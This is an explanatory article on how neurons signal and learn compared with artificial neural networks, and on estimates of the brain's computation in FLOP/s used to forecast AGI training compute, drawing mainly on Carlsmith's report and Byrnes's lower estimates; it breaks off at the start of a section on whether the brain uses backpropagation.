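# The human brain as a model for training general AI: signalling, learning and the estimates of compute and time built on them

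## How do brains and machine-learning systems signal and learn?

The human brain is a network of tens of billions of nerve cells, or neurons, that pass electrical and chemical signals to one another. Experience changes the connections between neurons, and many neuroscientists think learning consists largely of these changes. An artificial neural network is a computer program with a loosely similar structure. It passes numbers through weighted connections, and training adjusts the weights. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems use such networks.

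The brain can do the full range of human cognitive work, and many AI developers would like to build a machine with roughly that range, called a general AI or AGI. Some forecasters have therefore used the brain as a yardstick. They estimate how much computation the brain's signalling amounts to, infer how much computation it would take to train a machine of similar ability, and estimate the year in which somebody could afford it. Knowing how neurons signal and how neural networks train helps in judging this method.

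### One signal through the brain

A typical neuron has a cell body, branching dendrites that receive most incoming signals, and a long axon that carries signals away. The axon splits at its far end, and each branch meets another cell at a synapse, the junction where one neuron's signal affects the next. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), cites a count of about 86 billion neurons in the adult male brain. A neuron has between 100 and 100,000 synapses on it, typically 10,000, according to Stony Brook University's *Synaptic Transmission in the Central Nervous System*.

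The inside of a resting neuron is at about −70 millivolts (thousandths of a volt) relative to the outside. When a signal arrives at an excitatory synapse, positive ions flow in and raise the voltage slightly. The rise is about 1 millivolt in the spinal neurons of the knee-jerk reflex, the example in Neuroscience Online's *Synaptic Transmission in a Simple Reflex Circuit*. The neuron fires only if the voltage reaches a threshold, which Oregon State University's *Communication Between Neurons* puts at −55 millivolts, so the inputs must add up to 15 millivolts. That would take fifteen inputs if each contributed exactly 1 millivolt and nothing leaked away.

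In practice the charge leaks away. A single input's effect lasts only about 20 milliseconds in Neuroscience Online's example, so to add up, inputs have to arrive close together, either from many synapses at once or from one synapse in rapid succession. Inhibitory synapses offset some of the excitation by pushing the voltage down, away from the threshold.

Once the voltage reaches the threshold, the neuron produces a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels down the axon. A spike lasts about a millisecond. Byrne explains in *Resting Potentials and Action Potentials* that spikes are all-or-nothing, and that a stronger stimulus makes them more frequent but not larger. He compares a spike to a fuse, which burns all the way to the end and burns no hotter if it is lit with a hotter match.

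At the end of the axon, the signal changes from electrical to chemical. Channels open and let in calcium, which makes tiny sacs release a chemical, the neurotransmitter, into the narrow gap between the cells. The transmitter drifts across, binds to receptors on the next neuron and opens channels there, which shifts that neuron's voltage by a millivolt or so. The crossing takes between half a millisecond and a millisecond, and then the same process starts over in the next cell.

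A spike that reaches a synapse may not release any transmitter, because release is partly a matter of chance. The probability that a vesicle, or sac of transmitter, releases its contents after a spike varies a great deal, even between synapses on the same axon, as Körber and Kuner (2016) describe in *Molecular Machines Regulating the Release Probability of Synaptic Vesicles at the Active Zone*. Neuroscientists often summarise a synapse's behaviour with a single number, the synaptic weight, which is the expected effect of one spike on the receiving neuron's voltage. Much of the comparison between brains and computers depends on how much this number leaves out.

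### Slower signals and lasting changes

Neurons send fast, point-to-point signals using spikes and synapses. They also release neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that can spread through the surrounding fluid and reach many cells at once. Their effects often last seconds or minutes, sometimes longer, according to *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling*. Researchers still debate how diffuse the release itself is, and *Synapse-like specializations at dopamine release sites orchestrate efficient and precise neuromodulatory signaling* notes that they have long disputed the idea that dopamine drifts freely from unspecialised sites. Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024), in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission*, describe an intermediate picture in which only about 1% of the swellings along dopamine axons form synapse-like contacts,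 but roughly a quarter contain the protein machinery that fast release requires.

Dopamine seems to signal errors in predicting reward. In experiments on macaques in the 1990s, 55 to 80% of recorded dopamine neurons fired more when a reward came unexpectedly, fired less when an expected reward failed to come, and did not change their firing when the reward was fully expected. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how closely this matched the "reward prediction error", the gap between expected and experienced value, which the computer scientists Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto had put at the centre of a learning algorithm in the 1980s. Later researchers replicated the finding many times, but they also found dopamine neurons that don't behave this way, and dopamine levels that climb as an animal approaches a reward it fully predicts, which the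 simple theory doesn't allow. The theory is a decent first approximation for one dopamine pathway, but it describes dopamine in general poorly.

Synapses also change strength with activity, which neuroscientists call plasticity. In the classic demonstration, in 1973, Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo stimulated a bundle of axons leading into the hippocampus (a brain region important for memory) in anaesthetised rabbits. They measured the response to a test pulse, delivered a rapid burst of stimulation, and tested again. According to OpenStax's *Synaptic Mechanisms of Long-Term Memory*, the response rose by 300% and stayed up for at least six hours. Low-frequency stimulation weakens synapses.

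The best-understood mechanism is a coincidence detector. One type of receptor on the receiving neuron lets calcium in only if transmitter arrives while that neuron's voltage is already well above rest. The calcium sets off a chain of reactions that adds receptors of another type, so the next spike has a larger effect, as Byrne explains in *Synaptic Plasticity*. The order of firing can also matter. A synapse typically strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weakens if the order is reversed, according to *Distinct dopaminergic spike-timing-dependent plasticity rules are suited to different functional roles*. At some synapses, dopamine affects the size and direction of the change.

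Drugs that block the coincidence-detecting receptor also impair learning and memory, which is good evidence that lasting changes in synaptic strength are involved in learning. OpenStax calls these changes the best-supported mechanism for memory, but adds that the link is still under debate.

### One training step in an artificial network

A very small artificial network might have two inputs, two units in the middle and one output. Each of its six connections has one parameter, an adjustable number that multiplies whatever passes through. Large language models have billions of parameters but use the same kind of arithmetic. In this example, the inputs are 1.0 and 0.5, and the correct output is 1.0.

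Each middle unit takes a weighted sum of the inputs:

- Unit A, with parameters 0.6 and 0.4: 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8
- Unit B, with parameters −0.5 and 0.2: −0.5 × 1.0 + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.4

Each unit then applies a simple rule, which here replaces a negative sum with zero. A passes on 0.8 and B passes on 0, and these numbers are the units' activations. The rule loosely resembles a neuron's threshold. Without some nonlinear rule of this kind, a stack of layers could do no more than a single layer.

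The output unit has parameters 0.5 (for A) and 0.9 (for B), so the network's answer is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.4. The correct answer is 1.0, so the error is 0.6.

Training means changing the parameters to reduce the error. For the connection from A to the output, the change is a small step size (say 0.1) times the error times A's activation, or 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.048. This raises the parameter from 0.5 to 0.548. The connection from B stays at 0.9 because B's activation was zero, so its connection did not contribute to the error. This is a simple example of credit assignment, the problem of working out which connections to change and in which direction.

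The connections further back are harder to adjust, because they affect the output only through A and B. The standard method, backpropagation, passes the error backwards through the layers. A's share of the error is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so A's two input parameters rise from 0.6 to 0.63 and from 0.4 to 0.415. B's don't change. With the same inputs, the output is now about 0.46 instead of 0.40. This completes one training step, and real training repeats such steps over enormous numbers of examples.

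### Counting the arithmetic

Producing the first answer took six multiplications and three additions, or nine FLOP. A FLOP (floating point operation) is one arithmetic operation on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s measures speed, in operations per second. The quantities involved are so large that people compare them by order of magnitude, or factor of ten. For example, 10¹⁹ is nine orders of magnitude, or a billion times, larger than 10¹⁰.

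ResNet-152, an image-recognition network, uses about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify one image and took about 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, in an example that Carlsmith takes from Danny Hernandez and Dario Amodei. Training takes far more compute because it involves running the network many times and correcting its parameters. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the AI company DeepMind, played about 5 million games against itself in training. In what follows, "training compute" means the total FLOP used to adjust a model's parameters. It excludes the compute used to run the finished model, which is far smaller per use.

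Carlsmith points out that memory, and the speed at which data moves in and out of it, often limit a computer before arithmetic does. His estimates assume that a computer has enough of both, so one with the right rated FLOP/s might still fall short.

### How close is the comparison?

| In the brain | In the network | Quality of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Synapse | Parameter | Fair. Both scale a signal's effect, but synapses are noisy and their strength shifts within milliseconds |
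| Spike | Activation | Loose. A spike either happens or doesn't; an activation is a graded number, more like a rate of spiking |
| Plasticity | Parameter update | Very loose. Both change connection strengths, by rules that may differ a great deal |

Parameters were partly modelled on synapses. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) lists synaptic weights as learnable parameters among the features that deep learning took from biology. But a synapse's effect can change from one spike to the next, while a parameter stays fixed as the network runs. In one of Byrne's examples, a second spike 20 milliseconds after the first has twice the effect. At a different synapse, a second spike 200 milliseconds after the first has less effect than the first. A neuron's outgoing synapses are also usually all excitatory or all inhibitory, whereas an artificial unit can have both positive and negative connections.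 This difference may not matter much, because Etter reports that networks that follow the biological rule can train as efficiently as ordinary ones if inhibition balances excitation in the right way.

Stony Brook University says that a neuron typically makes between 1 and 25 synaptic contacts with each neuron it connects to. A count of the brain's equivalent parameters could therefore change by more than a factor of ten, depending on whether a parameter corresponds to one contact or to the whole connection.

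Spikes and activations differ mostly in timing. The toy network calculated each activation only once, but a neuron keeps sending spikes over time. A single activation might represent a burst of spikes or a long period with almost none, so anyone converting spikes into arithmetic has to choose how short to make each time step.

For learning, it helps to put the two rules next to each other. In the toy network, the change in an output parameter was

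step size × error × activation of the sending unit.

*Dynamics of striatal action selection and reinforcement learning* models certain synapses from the cortex onto the striatum, a region involved in choosing actions, with a rule that looks rather similar:

dopamine factor × activity of the receiving neuron × activity of the sending neuron.

The learning rules for backpropagation and dopamine each include a term for the sending unit and a term that depends on the outcome. But backpropagation computes a separate error for every unit, while dopamine spreads to many synapses at once and carries much the same signal to each. Etter thinks such global signals probably aren't the brain's main solution to credit assignment, though they may work together with local ones. He also notes that standard training separates learning from running the model, which brains probably don't do.

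### From counting signals to naming a date

Older forecasts left out most of this. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil relied heavily on when computer hardware would equal the brain. Both recognised the obvious objection that hardware does nothing without the right software, and they offered further arguments. Carlsmith gives a more useful version of the objection, which is that machine learning requires enough hardware to train a system, not just to run it. Training uses computation and data to produce software that nobody would know how to write by hand, so an estimate of training compute begins to quantify the software problem too. Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra built her 2020 forecast on this idea, using brain estimates as one input.

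In its simplest form the inference goes like this:

1. Count the signals that cross the brain's synapses each second.
2. Convert that count into FLOP/s by deciding how many operations each signal is worth.
3. Multiply by the number of seconds of experience that the system needs in order to learn.
4. Take the product as the training compute.
5. Find the year in which a developer could afford that much.

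Steps 2 and 3 involve the most guesswork, and their errors multiply together. If each estimate is ten times too high, the training compute comes out a hundred times too high. This error has a smaller effect on the estimated date if affordable computation keeps growing quickly. With tenfold growth every three years, it would shift the date by six years. If growth slowed to tenfold every ten years, it would shift the date by twenty.

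People often conflate the claim that the brain shows *how* to train a general AI with the claim that it shows *how much* computation and time the training takes.

Some history supports the claim about method. Etter traces convolutional networks, a standard design for image recognition, to the layered organisation of the visual system, and Sutton and Barto's algorithm grew out of research on how animals learn. But Etter also describes a long record of failed attempts to apply ideas from neuroscience. Knowing a brain's wiring also falls far short of knowing how it works. Scientists have had a map of the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but Carlsmith reported in 2020 that nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations.

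Carlsmith estimates how many FLOP/s would be *enough* to do what the brain does, given the right software, which he warns may be very hard to create. The most efficient machine might need far fewer. He explicitly doesn't assume that the brain performs anything like FLOP, or that brains and computers share a design. The claim about quantity could therefore be roughly right even if engineers never copy anything from biology. Engineers might also learn a crucial learning rule from neuroscience even if every published count of the brain's operations is off by a factor of a thousand.

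Step 3 connects the two claims, because how much experience a learner needs depends on how it learns. If children learn by a much better rule than backpropagation, a machine will need more experience than a child, and we could not work out how much more from the brain's FLOP/s, even if we knew that figure exactly.

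## How much computation does the brain's signalling represent?

The first two steps of that calculation are to count the brain's signals and convert the count into FLOP/s. Estimates differ enormously. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed to copy a whole brain into software. As Carlsmith reports them, their figures ranged from 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for a coarse model of groups of neurons to 10⁴³ FLOP/s for a model that tracks individual molecules. Almost all of that gap comes from how much biological detail the model includes.

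Carlsmith, who trained in philosophy, consulted more than 30 experts, most of them neuroscientists, and tried four methods. He gives most weight to the mechanistic method, which estimates how many FLOP/s it would take to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to perform the same tasks. Of the other three, one scales up from a part of the brain whose job computers can already do, one starts from the brain's energy supply, and one compares the brain's internal communication with a computer's.

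### What a model can leave out

A neuron does a great deal of chemistry to stay alive and working. Carlsmith argues that this chemistry affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals the cell sends to other cells. A model of a neuron therefore has to respond to the same incoming signals with the same outgoing signals, and it can summarise or skip the rest. A model that does this for every cell that contributes to a task should perform the task as well as the brain does. Carlsmith credits the idea to Dario Amodei, who was then an adviser to Open Philanthropy.

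This is a good reason to ignore single molecules, but it doesn't show that the remaining work takes little computation. A cell could do a great deal of computation to turn a few simple inputs into a few simple outputs. Carlsmith gives the example of factoring. Computers took roughly 900 core-years to break one number about 800 bits long into its two prime factors, although the number and its factors fit in a few lines of text. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, but estimating how much computation they do still requires examining what they actually do.

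His formula adds up three costs:

Total FLOP/s = standard neuron signalling + learning + other signalling

Standard signalling has two parts, the effect of each spike at a synapse and each neuron's "decision" about whether to fire.

### Counting the spikes

The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ synapses in total. The estimate of computation also depends on how often a spike arrives at each synapse.

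Some neurons can fire more than 100 times a second, and many older estimates of the brain's computing power assumed an average rate of about 100. Recordings from living brains usually show between 0.01 and 10 spikes a second. Even these rates may overstate the average, because electrodes are more likely to pick up busy cells than quiet ones. Carlsmith cites an estimate that more than 90% of the neurons in a cat's primary visual cortex hardly fire at all.

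He relies most on evidence about the brain's energy supply. Every spike lets ions across the neuron's membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back, so the energy supply limits the number of spikes. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated that the human cortex has enough energy for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. Even with assumptions that all tended to understate the energy each spike uses, Lennie got only 0.94. At an average of 1.8, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and at 13 it would use more than the whole body does.

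Carlsmith settles on 0.1 to 1 spikes a second. The count is then:

- Low end: 10¹⁴ synapses × 0.1 spikes per second = 10¹³ spikes through synapses per second
- High end: 10¹⁵ synapses × 1 spike per second = 10¹⁵ spikes through synapses per second

An average of 10 spikes a second would raise the high end tenfold, but that average would require Lennie's estimate to be off by one or two orders of magnitude.

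### From spikes to FLOP/s

In the toy network of the previous section, each connection needed a multiplication and an addition. A spike needs only the addition, because it either arrives or doesn't. If it arrives, the model adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's voltage, which takes one FLOP. The arithmetic can also be less precise than a standard FLOP, which uses 32-bit numbers. Estimates of how finely the brain can set a synapse's strength vary, but most are a few bits, and Carlsmith guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough.

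An estimate of one FLOP per spike leaves out the shape of the current that each spike sets off, which rises and falls over some milliseconds. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allows 40 FLOP per spike to reproduce that shape. The estimate also leaves out the partly random release of transmitter, but most network models ignore this too, and random numbers take little compute to generate. Carlsmith's high figure is 100 FLOP per spike, which covers Sarpeshkar's 40 with a margin. Multiplying 10¹³–10¹⁵ spikes per second by 1–100 FLOP per spike gives 10¹³–10¹⁷ FLOP/s for synapses.

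He assumes here that a synapse needs no computation while no spike is arriving. Many brain simulations update synapses even then. One that updated every synapse once a millisecond would make 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ updates a second, each requiring at least one FLOP. He regards this extra computation as an engineering problem, since the brain's tasks don't seem to require it. But it matters when comparing his figures with an actual machine, because today's hardware often wastes operations multiplying by zero.

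Firing decisions look negligible at first, because the brain has thousands of times fewer neurons than synapses. But a model may need to check every neuron a thousand times a second, while a typical synapse receives a spike once a second or less. The two differences roughly cancel out. The cost then depends on which model of a neuron is good enough:

| Model of the neuron | Work per neuron | FLOP/s for 10¹¹ neurons |
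|---|---|---|
| A simple rule like the one in the toy network | 1 FLOP every 10 milliseconds | 10¹³ |
| Eugene Izhikevich's spiking model, two short equations that reproduce many known firing patterns | 13 FLOP every millisecond | about 10¹⁵ |
| The Hodgkin–Huxley model, classic equations for the ion currents across the membrane | 120 FLOP every tenth of a millisecond | about 10¹⁷ |

Carlsmith thinks a Hodgkin–Huxley model of every neuron would be more detailed than necessary, and he suspects that most computational neuroscientists with an opinion would agree. Simple models predict some neurons well. The neuroscientist Markus Meister described one whose predictions of how retinal cells respond to a naturalistic film had an 80% correlation with the real responses. The cells' responses to repeated showings had a correlation of only 85 to 90% with each other, so there was little left to predict.

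This is decent evidence about the retina but weaker evidence about the rest of the brain, where researchers rarely know what a circuit is for and so can't tell whether a model's errors matter. Many of the tests also use neurons in a dish and inject current straight into the cell body, which bypasses any processing the dendrites would have done. Carlsmith compares the problem to predicting a conversation from its volume and turn-taking. A model could do this quite accurately and still be unable to produce a meaningful sentence.

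Learning is one of the largest uncertainties in the estimate, since no one knows what learning rule the brain uses. Carlsmith estimates how much compute some candidate rules would need. A rule that strengthens or weakens a synapse according to the activity on both sides of it takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Backpropagation and related methods roughly double the compute needed to run a network, because the backward pass takes about as much as the forward one. Some more elaborate methods from machine learning would take vastly more, but he found nobody who thinks the brain uses them.

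Physical changes in the brain also tend to be slow. In adult mice, only 3 to 5% of dendritic spines (the small bumps on which many synapses sit) disappeared and formed over two weeks. Lennie's energy figures would likewise suggest that learning takes less computation than signalling if energy use tracked computation, though it may not. Standard signalling takes up more than half of the energy used in the neocortex, which leaves less than half for learning and everything else.

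Carlsmith guesses from this evidence that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover learning as well. Not all of the experts he consulted agreed. Konrad Kording, for instance, suggested that the brain may adjust its ion channels as it learns, and it has far more ion channels than synapses.

Adding up these budgets leaves the total at 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, to the nearest order of magnitude. The range for synapses spans four orders of magnitude, of which one comes from the number of synapses, one from the firing rate and two from the FLOP per spike. Better measurements could narrow the number of synapses and the firing rate, but the FLOP per spike depends on a judgement about which details matter.

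### What the count may miss

The biggest worry is that the simple count leaves out computation in the dendrites. It treats a neuron as a single point that adds up its inputs, but a branch of a dendrite can respond nonlinearly to its own inputs and even produce its own spikes. In one set of recordings from live animals, dendrites spiked 5 to 10 times as often as the cell body. Each branch might therefore perform some of the computation of a separate unit in an artificial network.

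Amodei suggested a reason why this might not cost much. Suppose that a neuron has 1,000 inputs, that each addition costs 1 FLOP and that each nonlinear step costs 10:

- As a single point, the neuron needs 1,000 additions and one nonlinear step, or 1,010 FLOP.
- With ten branches of 100 inputs each, the branches need 10 × (100 + 10) = 1,100 FLOP and the cell body needs another 10 + 10 = 20, for a total of 1,120.

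The branching neuron can perform more interesting computations with 11% more arithmetic. Dendrites form a tree, so a neuron can't have more branches than inputs, which means that under these assumptions the arithmetic could increase at most about elevenfold.

However, this example counts computation for every input at every time step, whereas Carlsmith counts it only when a spike arrives. If each of the 1,000 inputs receives one spike a second, then on average one spike arrives per millisecond, which takes 1 FLOP. A model that also had to update 100 branches every millisecond would need at least 100 times as much computation. Carlsmith acknowledges that dendrites could raise his estimate by a factor of 100 or 1,000 in this way. But many models of dendrites use fewer branches, and an efficient program might not need to update them all so often.

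The most striking evidence for a high figure comes from a 2020 preprint in which David Beniaguev and colleagues trained an artificial network to imitate a detailed computer model of a single neuron from the cortex. They needed a network with seven layers of 128 channels each to predict the model neuron's spikes to the millisecond. Most of the difficulty came from one type of receptor, a coincidence detector that helps synapses strengthen. When they removed its effect from the model neuron, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough.

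Carlsmith calculates that the deep network does about 10 million multiply-and-add operations for each millisecond of the neuron's activity, or 2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. At that rate, 10¹¹ neurons would require 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s, which is 20,000 times the top of his range.

He takes this as a sign that neurons may be more complicated than the simple models allow, but not as strong evidence by itself. The researchers called their network an upper bound and thought that a smaller one would probably work. They also required very precise predictions of both spikes and voltage, and the brain may not need that precision.

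A neuron also can't necessarily do what a network that predicts it can do. Forecasters may need a supercomputer to predict a hurricane, but this doesn't mean that a hurricane can do what a supercomputer does. Beniaguev and colleagues proposed testing this directly by training a real cortical neuron to do something that their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. Success would be very strong evidence for the high figure. Paul Christiano, another adviser to Open Philanthropy, told Carlsmith that he was very sceptical that a single neuron could do it.

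Slower chemical signals and non-neuronal cells clearly affect behaviour, but as far as anyone can tell, modelling them adds less to the total computation. Neuropeptides, for example, are signalling molecules that drift through the fluid between cells and often act on whole groups of cells. A nerve ending may have to fire several hundred times to release one packet of them, so a model would have far fewer of these releases to process than spikes.

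Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons. The best evidence that some glia process information comes from astrocytes, star-shaped cells that wrap around synapses. In zebrafish, astrocytes appear to accumulate evidence that the fish's actions aren't working and then switch its behaviour. Some astrocytes respond to neurons in little more than a tenth of a second, but much of their signalling takes seconds. Astrocytes make up perhaps 20 to 40% of glia, so they could account for most of the brain's computation only if each one needed several times as much as a neuron. That can't be ruled out. Carlsmith acknowledges that slow processes can be complicated, and the neuroscientist Eve Marder told him that slow and fast processes interact more than the usual models suggest.

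Expert opinion also depends on which experts are asked. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop on copying brains into software, participants favoured a level of detail that would require between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁵ FLOP/s, entirely above Carlsmith's range. Attendees may have been unusually interested in detailed simulation. Carlsmith warns that his own choice of experts may have been biased in the opposite direction.

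### The case for a lower figure

Steven Byrnes, who writes about how to build AI that works like the brain, thinks the range is too high. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), he calls 10¹⁴ FLOP/s a "very conservative upper bound" on what a human-level system would need to run.

He disagrees partly about the numbers. He thinks 10¹⁴ synapses is a much better guess than 10¹⁵, partly because the higher figure comes from counting too many neurons as pyramidal cells, the large cells of the cortex that have thousands of synapses each. (The same objection applies to multiplying Beniaguev's network by 10¹¹.) He also prefers 0.1 spikes a second to 1, and he sees no need for more than 1 FLOP per spike. In one model he finds plausible, dendrites do little more than apply the logical operations AND and OR to their inputs, which would take much less than 1 FLOP per spike.

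Byrnes's main argument is that nobody would have to simulate neurons. A laptop can multiply two numbers in a few steps. It could also simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator doing the same multiplication, but that would be orders of magnitude slower. Similarly, if engineers understood what the brain's neurons compute, they could program that directly. Byrnes lowers his estimate by a factor of about 100 for this and says he has no justification for the number. Together, his adjustments would bring the requirement down to roughly 10¹¹ or 10¹² FLOP/s, which is 100 to 1,000 times below his ceiling of 10¹⁴.

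He later added an example from video games. The Super Nintendo, a console from 1990, generally ran at 3 megahertz. A programmer trying to emulate it perfectly on a PC struggled to do so in real time at 3 gigahertz, a thousand times the clock speed. But in the 1990s, 25-megahertz PCs had played the same games well with rougher emulators that needed some patches.

The console example is a good illustration, but it also shows where the argument is weakest. The people who wrote the rough versions knew what the console was for and could see at once whether a game was playable. Neuroscientists don't know what most of the brain's circuits are for, so they can't yet tell which shortcuts are safe. Byrnes deals with this by assuming that people have known how to build a human-level system for about three years and have had time to make it efficient, and he asks how much computation it would then need.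 His main doubt is that researchers might miss some principle that saves the brain many orders of magnitude of work, and make up for it with brute-force computation.

In *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, a summary of his longer work, Carlsmith (2020) also finds the reasons for estimates below his range more convincing than the reasons for estimates above it. Neurons are noisy and often duplicate one another's activity, so modelling each one may be unnecessary. Evolution had to work with slow, unreliable parts and could never redesign the brain from scratch. Applying the mechanistic method to a computer chip, by counting the events in its components, might well overestimate the chip's FLOP/s.

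The ceiling of 10¹⁴ is close to the 8.3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s of an RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card. Byrnes put a 75% probability on the claim that a high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run, at human speed, a system as good at science as the mathematician John von Neumann. That claim depends on more than FLOP/s. The card would be too slow if its program had to do work at silent synapses, and it has far too little memory to store a separate number for each of 10¹⁴ synapses.

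Byrnes replies that an adult brain stores far less useful information than its synapse count suggests. He first estimated at most about 10 gigabytes, based on a comparison with language models. In June 2024 he raised this limit to about 100 gigabytes, after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. A system at the top of the new range wouldn't fit in the 16 gigabytes he had originally assumed, but he kept his headline probabilities. His argument about arithmetic seems considerably stronger than his argument about memory.

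### Checks from communication, vision and energy

The communication method tries to avoid having to decide how much computation each spike represents. A machine wastes arithmetic capacity if it can't move data quickly enough, and vice versa, so one might be able to infer a brain's arithmetic capacity from its communication capacity. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, made such an estimate using traversed edges per second (TEPS). This measure comes from a test in which a computer searches a large random network of points and links, and each step along a link counts as one traversed edge.

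AI Impacts treated a spike crossing a synapse as one traversal and estimated that the brain manages 0.18 to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. In eight leading supercomputers it found about 1.7 billion TEPS for every TFLOP/s (a trillion FLOP/s). Division gives the brain's supposed FLOP/s:

- Low end: 1.8 × 10¹³ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 11,000 TFLOP/s, or 1.1 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s
- High end: 6.4 × 10¹⁴ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁹ ≈ 380,000 TFLOP/s, or 3.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

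AI Impacts gives the range as about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. The small difference at the top depends on rounding. The ratio is 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, and using 500 gives an upper end of 3.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

Carlsmith reports these figures without having vetted them. They are less independent of his own estimate than they look, because the brain's TEPS are spikes through synapses, and the AI Impacts range lies inside his range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per second. The AI Impacts compute estimate is higher because it in effect assigns nearly 600 FLOP to each spike through a synapse, while Carlsmith assigns 1 to 100.

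There is little reason to expect the supercomputers' ratio to hold in a brain. The best balance between arithmetic and communication depends on the resources each requires, which are very different in silicon and in living tissue. The ratio also varies among computers. In a passage that Byrnes quotes, the AI writer Jacob Cannell says that a graphics chip of about 2022 could do roughly 1,000 operations for every byte it fetched from memory, while for much of the earlier history of processors the ratio was close to one to one. He thinks it is close to one to one in the brain too, because synapses both store information and compute with it. At one FLOP per traversal, the same TEPS would imply only about 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s.

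Christiano loosely estimated how much information the brain moves around and found that it moves about as much as a V100 does, or less. The V100 is a data-centre chip that performs up to about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. On that comparison, the brain would need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, which is at least 100 times below the AI Impacts range.

The functional method starts from a job that computers can already do. Hans Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, and estimated that this would take 10⁹ calculations a second. The whole brain is 10³ to 10⁶ times larger than the retina, depending on whether one compares mass, neurons, synapses or something else, so it would need 10¹² to 10¹⁵. But the retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adjusting to different light levels. Deep networks that predict its output more fully would need roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for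 one retina, which scales up to 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ for a brain, although Carlsmith is very unsure of these numbers.

He makes a similar calculation for the visual cortex, using a network that needs about 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to classify ten images a second. His middle estimate assumes that matching human vision would take 100 times as much computation, and that the task uses 0.01 to 0.1% of the brain's capacity. These assumptions, which he calls "very made-up", give 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s for the whole brain. He treats the result as weak evidence that his main range isn't far too low.

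The limit method uses Landauer's principle, a physical limit on how little energy it takes to erase one bit of information. From the brain's power use of about 20 watts, Sandberg calculated that it can perform at most about 1.6 × 10²² irreversible operations a second. Carlsmith gets about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s for an ideal computer with the same power supply. The difference seems to come from the energy per bit. Sandberg used 1.3 × 10⁻²¹ joules, while the standard formula gives about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature.

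Neither number is a strict ceiling on the FLOP/s needed to match a brain. The brain may not do anything like a FLOP, and in theory a computer can perform arbitrarily complicated calculations while erasing very few bits. In practice the brain is probably nowhere near the limit, because it uses so much of its energy to send signals. Lennie attributed 28% of the neocortex's energy to keeping neurons at their resting voltage, 13% to reversing the ion flows from spikes and another 13% to spiking itself. Byrnes gives the example of a spike travelling along a bare axon, which uses more energy the longer the axon is but only moves one bit from one place to another. A typical spike in the cortex uses more than ten billion times the minimum energy for erasing a bit, and he doubts that it does millions of FLOP of unavoidable work.

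This also counts against scaling up Beniaguev's network to the whole brain. The resulting 2 × 10²¹ FLOP/s would be within a factor of four of what an ideal computer could do on the brain's power supply. That would be surprising, because the brain uses so much of its energy on communication.

### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is required below 10%. These probabilities are his own judgements, and he stresses that neuroscientists have reached no consensus.

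He explains "enough" by imagining someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river and wonders how many bricks to buy. The only bridge nearby is an old one. The builder can count its bricks or, if it's made of steel, work out how many bricks would do the same job, and might conclude that 100,000 are enough. A better design might need only 20,000, but the builder can't learn that from studying the old bridge.

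In the same way, 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could be enough even if the minimum is a thousand times lower. The gap may be smaller for some tasks. Christiano expects that at least some tasks use most of the brain's resources and are performed by the brain about as efficiently as possible. For those tasks, the computation the brain uses would be close to the minimum. Carlsmith didn't investigate this.

"Equivalent" is harder to define. A steel bridge isn't equal to any particular number of bricks. The brain's equivalent in FLOP/s might mean the least compute that could do its tasks, the least that could do them in a brain-like way, or the least needed by a system that engineers could realistically find by training. These numbers could be very different, and the last is the most relevant to forecasting.

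By 2020, hardware rated at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s was available, but nobody had the software to match the brain with it. Ten V100 GPUs reached that speed and cost about $100,000 in total. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, could perform 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of the mechanistic range.

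## Does the brain learn in the way neural networks are trained?

Nobody knows what rule the brain uses to change its synapses, so Carlsmith had to guess how much computation learning adds. Backpropagation is the obvious candidate, because it trains nearly all of today's AI systems and the brain has to solve the same credit assignment problem. But neuroscientists have doubted for decades that neurons could carry it out. More recently, an experiment on mice found feedback signals in the cortex that resemble backpropagation's errors, and engineers have trained fairly large networks with rules that neurons might be able to follow.

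### Why each unit needs its own error

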